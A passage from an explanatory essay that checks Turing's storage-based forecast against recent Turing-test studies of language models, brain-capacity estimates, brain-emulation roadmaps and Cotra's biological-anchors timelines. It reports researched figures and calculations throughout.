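Turing repeated the forecast in a BBC radio talk in May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said that existing computers might well be fast enough but probably had too little storage, and that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. That minimum is about 1.7 × 10⁷ bits, a sixtieth of his earlier figure. In the 1950 paper he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

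### When computers reached a billion bits

A billion bits is 125 megabytes. In 2001 Microsoft recommended 128 megabytes of working memory for Windows XP, so ordinary personal computers reached Turing's figure almost exactly when he expected.

Computers reached Turing's figure of 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, earlier if disks count, and his own method suggests that they should. He counted the Manchester machine's storage as 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 bits, and a few hundred bits elsewhere. The tracks, which did the job of a modern disk, made up 94% of the total. Personal computers commonly had 125-megabyte disks by the early 1990s, and large computer centres had as much disk storage in the early 1970s. Depending on how strict the measure is, the hardware therefore arrived anywhere from on time to nearly thirty years early.

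The tubes alone held 10,240 bits. Growth from that to a billion bits of working memory in fifty years averages 25.8% a year, or almost exactly tenfold per decade. The true improvement was greater, because these figures compare a rare and expensive research machine with a household computer.

### Fifty years later

The programs of 2000 fell far short of Turing's forecast. Moor (2001) concluded in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* that the results of the 2000 Loebner contest, an annual competition for conversational programs, had disproved the forecast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, simple lines of questioning easily exposed all the entrants of the preceding decade.

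Later claims of success rested on small trials. *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* (Strickland, 2008) reported that several programs at the 2008 contest came close to fooling 30% of the judges. In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman fooled 33%, and news reports announced that a computer had passed the Turing test. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991. None of these trials was large enough to show how an average questioner would do.

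The 30% mark comes from Turing's forecast and is not the pass mark for his test. For the test itself, he proposed that questioners first play the game with a man pretending to be a woman. The machine would do well if they made as many mistakes with it as they had with the man. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a third standard, under which a machine passes if it convinces the questioner that it is the human more often than chance. The right threshold for checking the forecast is 70% correct identifications. If questioners can't tell a machine from a human at all, they should be right 50% of the time.

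### The 2025 result

Language models met both thresholds about 25 years after Turing's date. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each questioner chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with an older model, GPT-4o, and with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. Some versions of the newer models received only brief instructions to convince the questioner that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

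*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the final version of the study, covers 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. The table shows how often questioners correctly picked the human, calculated from the paper's win and loss counts.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% | 27% |
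| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 55% | 35% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 74% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% | 65% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% | 78% |

With the persona, both models met Turing's forecast. Questioners who faced GPT-4.5 mistook the machine for the human 73% of the time, which is worse than chance. The highest rate of correct identification in the four persona results was 55%, for undergraduates who faced LLaMa. The upper end of its margin of error is about 64%, still below Turing's limit of 70%.

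ELIZA's score shows how easy the 70% threshold can be. Online workers correctly identified the human against ELIZA only 73% of the time, although the original program ran in about a million bits of memory, a thousandth of what Turing allowed. Jones and Bergen found that many people judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. That mistake would have been much less likely in 2000, when few people expected a computer to be fluent and polite. The difficulty of the game therefore depends on what questioners believe about machines, which Turing could hardly have predicted.

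### Replications and objections

The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Questioners picked the human 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa. Against ELIZA they reached 83%, so they were paying enough attention to notice a weak program. All the players were online workers, and their accuracy against both ELIZA and LLaMa was about ten percentage points higher than that of online workers in the five-minute games. The extra time may have helped, but questioners still did no better than guessing against LLaMa.

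A second objection is that the researchers did part of the model's work by writing its persona. Bergen partly accepts this, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires. A newer model has since managed it. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions written for human players and let it write its own prompt for a test in Finnish. They expected it to fail because its training data contain relatively little Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. But in 36 games with no time limit, judges picked the human as human in 17 and the model in 16, and were undecided in three. Judges who relied on slang and colloquial grammar did worse than chance.

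Thirty-six games is a small sample, but even the top of the margin of error, about 63% correct, is below Turing's threshold. Other formats have given less clear results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and the models passed for human only some of the time. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues tried the harder task of imitating a particular person in *Who are you?* (2026). They built a system on ten years of one team member's messages, and friends and colleagues picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. Twenty rounds are too few to distinguish that result from guessing.

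The larger dispute is whether success in the game shows intelligence. Turing's sample questions asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Jones and Bergen found that questioners tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from questioners who judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. To win, a machine must now withhold much of the information it could give, so Jones and Bergen regard the game as a test of humanlikeness. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) writes that some people who accept that language models have passed infer that the models think, while others deny it.

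Judging the forecast doesn't require settling this dispute, because Turing predicted how questioners would perform and called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss. His prediction came true, but later than he expected.

### Thousands of times more storage

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.5, but LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each they take up

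405 × 10⁹ × 16 = 6.5 × 10¹² bits,

or about 6,500 times Turing's figure. The hosted version that Jones and Bergen used may have stored each parameter in eight bits, which would halve this. The table compares it with a much smaller model and with the quantities in Turing's paper.

| Store | Bits | Multiple of Turing's 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester computer, 1950 | 1.65 × 10⁵ | 0.000165 |
| Practicable in 1950, according to Turing | 10⁷ | 0.01 |
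| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Turing's figure | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 32 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 128 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, 4 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1,620 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, 16 bits each | 6.5 × 10¹² | 6,480 |

The 6,500-fold gap overstates Turing's error, because LLaMa can do many things that the game does not require, such as writing software and translating between languages. Its developers also did not try to find the smallest model that could make small talk for five minutes.

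Direct evidence on small models is scarce. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) had language models, including one with 8 billion parameters, imitate one another. Success broadly followed the models' ranking on ordinary benchmarks, which suggests that small models are at a disadvantage. But imitating a person is a different task, and the persona results show that it depends heavily on style. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it is vastly more capable. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically for casual chat could probably meet the 70% threshold in a five-minute game, and perhaps the 50% one, but it would need at least 32 times the storage Turing forecast.

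A model of 10⁹ bits would have 250 million parameters at four bits each. Models of that size can write grammatical English but usually become incoherent within a few sentences. Turing's figure was therefore probably too low, by a factor that may be closer to 30 than to 6,500.

### Why the program came so late

The delay occurred because computer scientists lacked a way to produce a capable model, not because they lacked storage. A one-terabyte disk can hold all of LLaMa-3.1-405B, and such disks went on sale in 2007, eighteen years before the test. If a much smaller model would do, enough storage was available even earlier.

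Turing foresaw the difficulty of filling so much storage by hand. At his rate of a thousand digits a day, filling LLaMa's 6.5 × 10¹² bits would take about 390,000 people fifty years. Developers instead had the program learn from examples, a version of the alternative Turing proposed, but learning requires the computing speed that he thought unnecessary.

A desktop computer of 2000 would have been fast enough to play the imitation game. A language model with 250 million parameters does about two operations per parameter for each token, or half a billion operations. A desktop processor of that time did roughly a billion operations a second, so it could have produced two tokens a second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training on a trillion tokens, a modest amount by current standards, would therefore take 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. This would have taken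 the same processor nearly 50,000 years, and a thousand such processors almost 50 years.

Researchers also had to find a suitable design for the program. Wellyanto and colleagues credit the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with making success in the game possible after decades of failure. The transformer was introduced in 2017, a date that a forecaster in 1950 could not have derived from a storage trend.

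The 25-year gap also depends on the format of the game. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of those in which the partner was a program. By that measure, programs met Turing's threshold a little before 2025, but the players had less time than he specified and could not compare a human and a machine side by side.

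Even if storage did set the date, a forecaster would need to know the requirement quite precisely. An underestimate delays the forecast event by

delay = tenfold time × log₁₀(actual requirement / estimated requirement).

Memory prices fell tenfold about every five years over the long run. At that pace, a 32-fold error means a delay of 7.5 years, and a 6,480-fold error means a delay of 19 years. If capacity grows tenfold per decade, the delays double to 15 and 38 years. The estimates of the brain's storage capacity that Turing quoted spanned a factor of 100,000. Using the highest instead of the lowest would move the date by 25 years at the faster rate or 50 years at the slower one, even if he predicted the growth of storage accurately.

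## Forecasts from the storage and computing needs of a brain

Turing based his figure of a billion bits on a guess about the brain, and later forecasters have repeated the argument with better knowledge of the brain's anatomy. They estimate how much a human brain stores and how fast it computes, then extend the trend in how much capacity a fixed sum of money buys to find the year when it will match the brain's. The argument is attractive because brains are intelligent, so a machine of equal capacity should in principle be enough, but estimates of the brain's storage differ by a factor of more than ten million.

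### What people remember

The lowest estimate comes from testing memory instead of counting cells. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the method, which the psychologist Thomas Landauer used in 1986. He treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many tests were multiple choice, which can detect even a vague memory, and a comparison group that had never seen the material showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer divided the information retained by the time spent studying and got about two bits a second for every kind of material.

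Someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours (57,600 seconds) a day over 70 years would store

2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 370 megabytes, three times Turing's figure. Mollica and Piantadosi, in *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, note that Landauer's other methods gave the same order of magnitude, though his work also drew a detailed critique. They estimate that knowing English takes about 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it for the meanings of words.

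Both estimates are probably far too low as hardware requirements. They measure what people have learned and leave out the machinery needed to use it, and Landauer did not test skills such as riding a bicycle. A language model of 10⁹ bits has 80 times the storage that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate for English, yet it usually becomes incoherent within a few sentences.

### What synapses can hold

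Most other estimates multiply the number of synapses by how much each one stores. A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell, or neuron, passes signals to another, and learning changes the junction's strength. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives 10 to 100 terabytes, which a 2012 article described as the usual range among computational neuroscientists. The upper end assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and one byte per synapse. At one byte per synapse, AI Impacts' count of 180 to 320 trillion synapses would give 180 to 320 terabytes.

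The byte per synapse was an assumption until Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) derived a figure from measurements in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, from three rats. In 17 cases, the same fibre from one neuron made two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses had experienced the same signals, so any difference in size showed how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size. The typical variation was only 8.3%, while the largest synapses were 60 times the size of the smallest.

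To count how many sizes fit in that range, Bartol and colleagues required neighbouring sizes to be far enough apart to tell them apart 69% of the time. With a variation of 8.3%, each size must be about 17% larger than the one below it, so the number of sizes is

N = ln 60 / ln 1.168 ≈ 26,

and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A brain with 100 trillion such synapses would hold 59 terabytes. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reported a capacity of around a quadrillion bytes, or 1,000 terabytes. At 4.7 bits each, that would take 1.7 quadrillion synapses, at least five times AI Impacts' count.

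The same research group has since revised the figure slightly downwards. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) found 24 distinguishable sizes and a capacity of 4.1 to 4.6 bits. The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) announced that the brain could store ten times more than previously thought, but compared this with older assumptions, not the 2015 result. Other parts of the brain may store less per synapse. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five sizes, or about 2 bits, in another part of the hippocampus. If synapses averaged 2 bits, 100 trillion of them would hold 25 terabytes.

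All these figures describe how finely a synapse can vary, not how much a person can recall. In the matched pairs, for example, two synapses with the same history hold the same value twice.

A computer model of a brain also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculates that this takes 14 bytes per synapse, with five bytes to identify each of the two neurons and two to identify the contact point on each. For 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, halved because every synapse belongs to two neurons, the total is about 6,000 terabytes. Recording a synapse's connections takes 112 bits, while recording its strength takes fewer than five, so AI Impacts' range is much too low for a copy of a brain. Nowinski's estimates range from 140 to 95,000 terabytes, depending on the number of synapses and whether the map includes their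 positions and sizes.

### Moravec's forecast

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the retina because robot vision programs do a similar job. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he explains that a million nerve fibres each report an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

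10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This assumes that programmers could replace the rest of the brain with equally efficient code, although nobody knew what most of the brain computes. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an estimate he made in the 1970s that was a hundred times lower. He had counted the brain's switching operations and arrived at 10¹² a second, which people at the time still considered horribly pessimistic.

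His hardware forecast has held up well. The DGX Spark desktop can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times his figure, although these are four-bit operations, which are simpler than most computer instructions.

Moravec also claimed that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster computers. The best supercomputers of 1998 already had a few percent of the power he thought necessary, but he expected nobody to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the largest one available. If it was the typical one, he said, the field could advance faster by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Without firing most of their researchers, AI companies have since concentrated more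 and more chips in single training runs.

### The emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the hardware needed for a more literal copy of a brain. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and running a software model that reproduces its internal workings. Nobody knows how much detail this requires, so they gave separate estimates for several levels of detail, each with the earliest year in which $1 million would buy the hardware. They made two forecasts for processing, one based on the prices of ordinary computers and another, with faster growth, based on supercomputers.

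| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year | Operations a second | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 | 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Individual neurons that fire | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemical contents of neurons | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
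| Proteins | 10⁷ | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The dates are based on the assumption that a dollar buys ten times as much memory every 4.8 years and ten times as much processing every 3.7 or 6.4 years. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if modelling electrical activity is enough, which matches their forecast for supercomputers but not the one for ordinary computers. They admitted that their counts were debatable, but argued that exact numbers mattered little because a tenfold higher requirement adds only about five years.

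### How an error moves the date

Suppose a budget buys a capacity C today, and that capacity grows tenfold every T years. After t years it is C × 10^(t/T), so it reaches a requirement R when

t = T × log₁₀(R / C).

If the true requirement is kR rather than R, the wait is T × log₁₀ k longer. The same rule gave the delays for Turing's underestimate.

If capacity grows tenfold per decade, going from Landauer's 2.9 × 10⁹ bits to the 8,000 terabytes (6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits) for individual neurons would make the forecast date 73 years later, whether the original date was five or fifty years away.

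Sandberg and Bostrom's reassurance that exact numbers matter little holds only while hardware improves quickly. Since 2010 the price of working memory has taken at least 14 years to fall tenfold, so a tenfold error in estimating the memory needed now shifts the forecast by about three times as many years as they assumed.

An error in the growth rate lengthens the wait in proportion, so it adds more years when the gap is large. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes of working memory in 2019. Their growth rate over the 11-year wait implies that this much memory cost about $195 million in 2008. It would have cost about $12 million at the mid-2025 price of DDR4, and would cost $168 million at the late-2026 price of DDR5. Before adjusting for inflation, the shortage has therefore reversed nearly all of the fall in price since 2008.

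Processing has done better than storage. About 200 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cost $7.4 million at $37,000 each, can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second on eight-bit numbers. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the price of that capacity will fall to $1 million around 2030, between the two forecast dates of 2019 and 2042. An emulation that needs more than eight bits per number would take longer to become that affordable.

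### A hundred thousand scenarios

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single dates with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. For each one, the program drew at random:

- a level of detail, usually close to the electrical activity within neurons
- a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a curve for future computing power per dollar, fitted to past data and allowed to level off
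- the time that researchers need to develop a scanner and to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.

In the scenarios, emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Among the scenarios where it arrived, the median date was 2064, half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4% fell before 2040. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

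The results depend heavily on the computing curve, as Sandberg found when he repeated the exercise with other data and another formula.

| Past data and type of curve | Median date, if emulation arrives | Scenarios in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, levelling off | 2064 | 20% |
| Nordhaus, levelling off | 2059 | 51% |
| Constant exponential growth | 2115 | none |

The Nordhaus data give an earlier median even though they lead to a more pessimistic long-run forecast for computers. The median excludes most of the difficult scenarios because hardware never becomes good enough in them, and the easier scenarios that remain tend to finish early. Constant growth gives the latest median because the fitted line follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Choosing a different curve can move the median by half a century. Sandberg warned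 that the inputs were largely his own guesses.

He left storage out because he thought storage for any level of detail would very likely become affordable many years before the processing. The 2008 roadmap supports this for his central case, giving 2019 as the date for enough memory to model electrical activity and 2033 or 2068 for enough processing.

### Where storage could still be a limit

Sandberg was right about storing a finished model on disk. At the 2025 average price of about $15 a terabyte, enough disk space for even the largest of these estimates would cost less than a few dozen AI chips.

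| Estimate | Terabytes | Cost on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, from memory tests | 0.0004 | about half a cent |
| AI Impacts | 10–100 | $150–$1,500 |
| Bartol and colleagues, 100 trillion synapses | 59 | about $900 |
| Nowinski, middle case | 6,000 | $90,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual neurons | 8,000 | $120,000 |
| Nowinski, highest case | 95,000 | $1.4 million |

As much storage as AI Impacts estimates a human brain has been affordable for a long time. Its *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) put the price at $300 to $3,000, at most a seventy-thousandth of the cost of matching the brain's computation. Disk prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years until the decline stalled around 2011, so a million-dollar project could have bought 100 terabytes by about 2000.

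Running the model is different, because its contents must sit in fast memory. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing does. By the roadmap's figures, an 8,000-terabyte model of individual neurons would fill about 28,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, while 200 such chips could in theory do the arithmetic. Even at 1% of peak speed, the arithmetic would take about 20,000 chips, still fewer than the memory requires.

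If the model must include electrical activity within neurons, arithmetic becomes the larger requirement. The model's memory would fill about 35,000 chips, but its arithmetic would take 2 million, a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Sandberg's omission was therefore reasonable for the detailed models he had in mind, but not for simpler ones.

A shortage of memory is also harder to work around than a shortage of speed. A computer with a tenth of the required speed can still run a model in ten times the time, provided the whole model fits in its memory. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University that used 14,000 graphics processors to model 86 billion neurons. Although it ran at 1/120 of natural speed, the researchers still had to reduce the number of synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

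The raw scan is a clear exception to cheap disk storage. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 × 10⁻³ cubic metres, and a cube 10 nanometres wide has a volume of 10⁻²⁴ cubic metres. At one byte per cube, the images would take up

1.2 × 10⁻³ / 10⁻²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²¹ bytes,

or 1,200 exabytes. That is nearly three-quarters of all the disk capacity shipped in 2025, and it would cost about $18 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom also arrived at about 10²¹ bytes, for a compressed scan at a different resolution, and expected that much storage to cost $1 million by 2043. If disk capacity per dollar keeps growing as slowly as it has since 2012, the price will not fall that far until the end of the century.

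A tenfold increase in storage would cut one scan's share of a year's disk production to about 7%. Researchers could also avoid most of the storage problem by tracing the neurons as the images arrive, then deleting the images and keeping only the wiring map. Nowinski's 6,000-terabyte map is less than a hundred-thousandth the size of the scan. But slicing a brain destroys it, so once the images were deleted, nobody could go back to correct a mistake or look for a detail that turned out to matter.

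Storage is a small part of the cost of mapping smaller brains. Schons cites a 2023 estimate that a mouse brain would need about 500 petabytes, which would cost $7.5 million on disk. In the same estimate, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human checking of the traced neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, although Schons thinks newer methods could map the whole brain for $100 million.

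### Hardware without a program

The main objection to all these forecasts is that sufficient hardware would still need the right program. Merkle thought in 1988 that little more hardware than people already had might be enough, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware." The worm *C. elegans* shows how long it can take to find the right program. It has only 302 neurons, and Schons says that a 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Forty years later, researchers have a map of the worm's wiring and models that reproduce some of its behaviour, but no complete emulation. Schons attributes this to a lack of the data needed to set the strength and timing of each connection. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, and only while it is held still.

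A human brain presents the same problem on a much larger scale. The Fudan team had to guess most of the brain's wiring from a scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and more storage or computing power would not have revealed the missing connections.

Hardware sets an earliest date for emulating a brain at a known level of detail, since a program cannot run before a machine is large enough to hold it. This defence of the method is weaker for machine intelligence in general, because a program need not work like a brain. LLaMa-3.1-405B met Turing's threshold with about 0.8 terabytes of parameters, less than a tenth of the low end of AI Impacts' range. A date estimated from the brain could therefore be too late for a program with a more efficient design. It could also be too early for a program that nobody knows how to write.

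If the program arrives long after the hardware, the result is a hardware overhang, in which far more hardware exists than the program needs. The date formula, turned round, gives its size:

overhang = 10^(delay / tenfold time).

If capacity per dollar grows tenfold in a decade, a ten-year delay leaves a tenfold overhang. At the 49% annual growth of AI chips, the overhang would be 54-fold. The original budget could then pay to run many copies of the program at once, or to run one copy faster if the work can be divided among more chips.

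In Sandberg's simulation, $1 million most often paid for fewer than a thousand emulations when the first one arrived, but in the most extreme quarter of cases it paid for billions. These cases combined an unexpectedly simple brain with a late breakthrough in scanning or neuroscience, and he was unsure how seriously to take them. Disk storage already has a more modest overhang, by AI Impacts' estimate. Storing 100 terabytes cost about $1 million in 2000 and $1,500 in 2025, so by 2025 $1 million could store more than 600 copies of a program that size.

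## Forecasts of machine intelligence from computing growth

Cheap disks could hold a capable language model years before anyone could afford to train one. Since about 2020, the best-known hardware-based forecasts have therefore focused on when someone will be able to afford the training, with little about storage.

Training a model also takes far more computing than running it. In *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes an estimate that a human-level program would need 10¹⁶ operations a second, when a Japanese supercomputer could already do ten times as many. But he writes that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have taken tens to hundreds of years on the sort of medium-sized computer that runs it.

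### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when "transformative AI" might arrive. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with her, defines this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to 32%.

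Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train such a system, so Cotra made six guesses from biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists them:

- The lifetime anchor is the computing that a human brain does from birth to the age of 32.
- Three neural network anchors start from the brain's processing power and add what researchers know about how much data a network of a given size needs. They differ in horizon length, explained below.
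- The genome anchor is similar, but the network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons.

Her median requirements, with the algorithms of 2020, ran from about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor to more than 10⁴⁰ for evolution. For the neural network anchors,

training compute = F × H × D,

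where F is the number of operations for each second of the program's thinking, D is the number of examples it learns from, and H is the horizon length, or how many seconds of thinking it takes to find out whether a change to the program was an improvement. Guessing the next word gives an answer almost at once. Running a company may not give one for years. Going from a horizon of one second to one hour multiplies the requirement by 3,600.

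Each anchor is a range of possible requirements, and Cotra gave each one a weight. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, she gave the neural network anchors a combined 65%, including 30% for the medium horizon anchor. She reserved 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low.

The model then estimates how much computation developers can afford each year by multiplying the largest budget anyone would spend by the number of operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms reduce the computation required over time. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the weighted share of the ranges that falls below the amount of computation affordable that year. For example, if half of the medium-horizon range falls below that amount, that anchor contributes 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 percentage points.

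### One date by hand

Replacing the ranges with a single requirement makes it easier to see what drives the result. In February 2026 Alexander reviewed the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander puts the distance still to cross at twelve orders of magnitude. Developers can cross it with more operations or with better algorithms, so forecasters multiply the two together and call the product effective compute. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then

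years needed = 12 / log₁₀ g.

By Alexander's account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 3.6 is 0.556, which gives 21.6 years and a date of about 2042. Her median was in the early 2050s, partly because she assumed algorithmic improvement would reach a limit. Effective compute has actually grown about 10.7-fold a year, with the number of operations growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold.

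| Growth in effective compute per year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (tenfold in a decade) | 120 | 2140 |
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Cotra, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold (Cotra, with only algorithms corrected) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold (actual, according to Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the growth rate brings the forecast date for machine intelligence forward by ten years, nearly nine of which come from the correction for algorithms. A tenfold increase per decade would matter a great deal to someone planning a data centre, but it would put the date in the next century.

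The choice of horizon matters more than Alexander suggests. Lengthening it from a second to a year raises the computing requirement by 7.5 orders of magnitude, which adds 13 years at Cotra's growth rate and seven at the actual rate. Alexander argues that this choice makes little difference over a range of twelve orders of magnitude. The weighted average was close to a plausible middle value because the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, and Alexander admits that this may have been luck.

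### What went wrong with the inputs

Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computing, and so anticipated today's enormous data centres. She greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming gains of about 30% a year when the actual figure was nearer 200%.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition. The computing needed to match AlexNet, a celebrated 2012 program, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a goal nobody has reached. Later work suggested the opposite, because gains are much faster on hard tasks and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

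Cotra soon moved her median forecast earlier, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough.

A second retrospective concerns a successor model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. The model originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. In 2025, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* replaced its inputs and got about 2030. The better growth figures, to which Alexander attributes the change, moved the date only to late 2034 on their own, even though they raised growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year. The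 rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the computation required for full automation about 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. Crox concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data.

The requirement remains a weak point, as critics have long said. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* calls it the hard part and says Cotra got it seriously wrong. A post on the blog Cold Takes objected that the model "acts as if" developers will rely on brute-force trial and error, which they almost certainly won't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has appeared, and more computing has kept producing better systems, so Cotra's view has held up better than Yudkowsky's on that point. But her model gave less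 than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as fixed numbers.

### Ten times as many chips by the end of 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) made a prediction that is much easier to check and concerns only the world's supply of AI chips. The paper accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected the supply to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year.

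Dean split the growth into two factors. Each year, a square millimetre of chip would do 1.35 times as much work, in line with past progress, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the area they could produce. Dean expected makers to double their capacity for both each year, then divided that factor of two by 1.2 because the newer designs are harder to make.

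| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100-equivalents) | Estimate from Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 |
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 50, if growth is 2.5-fold |
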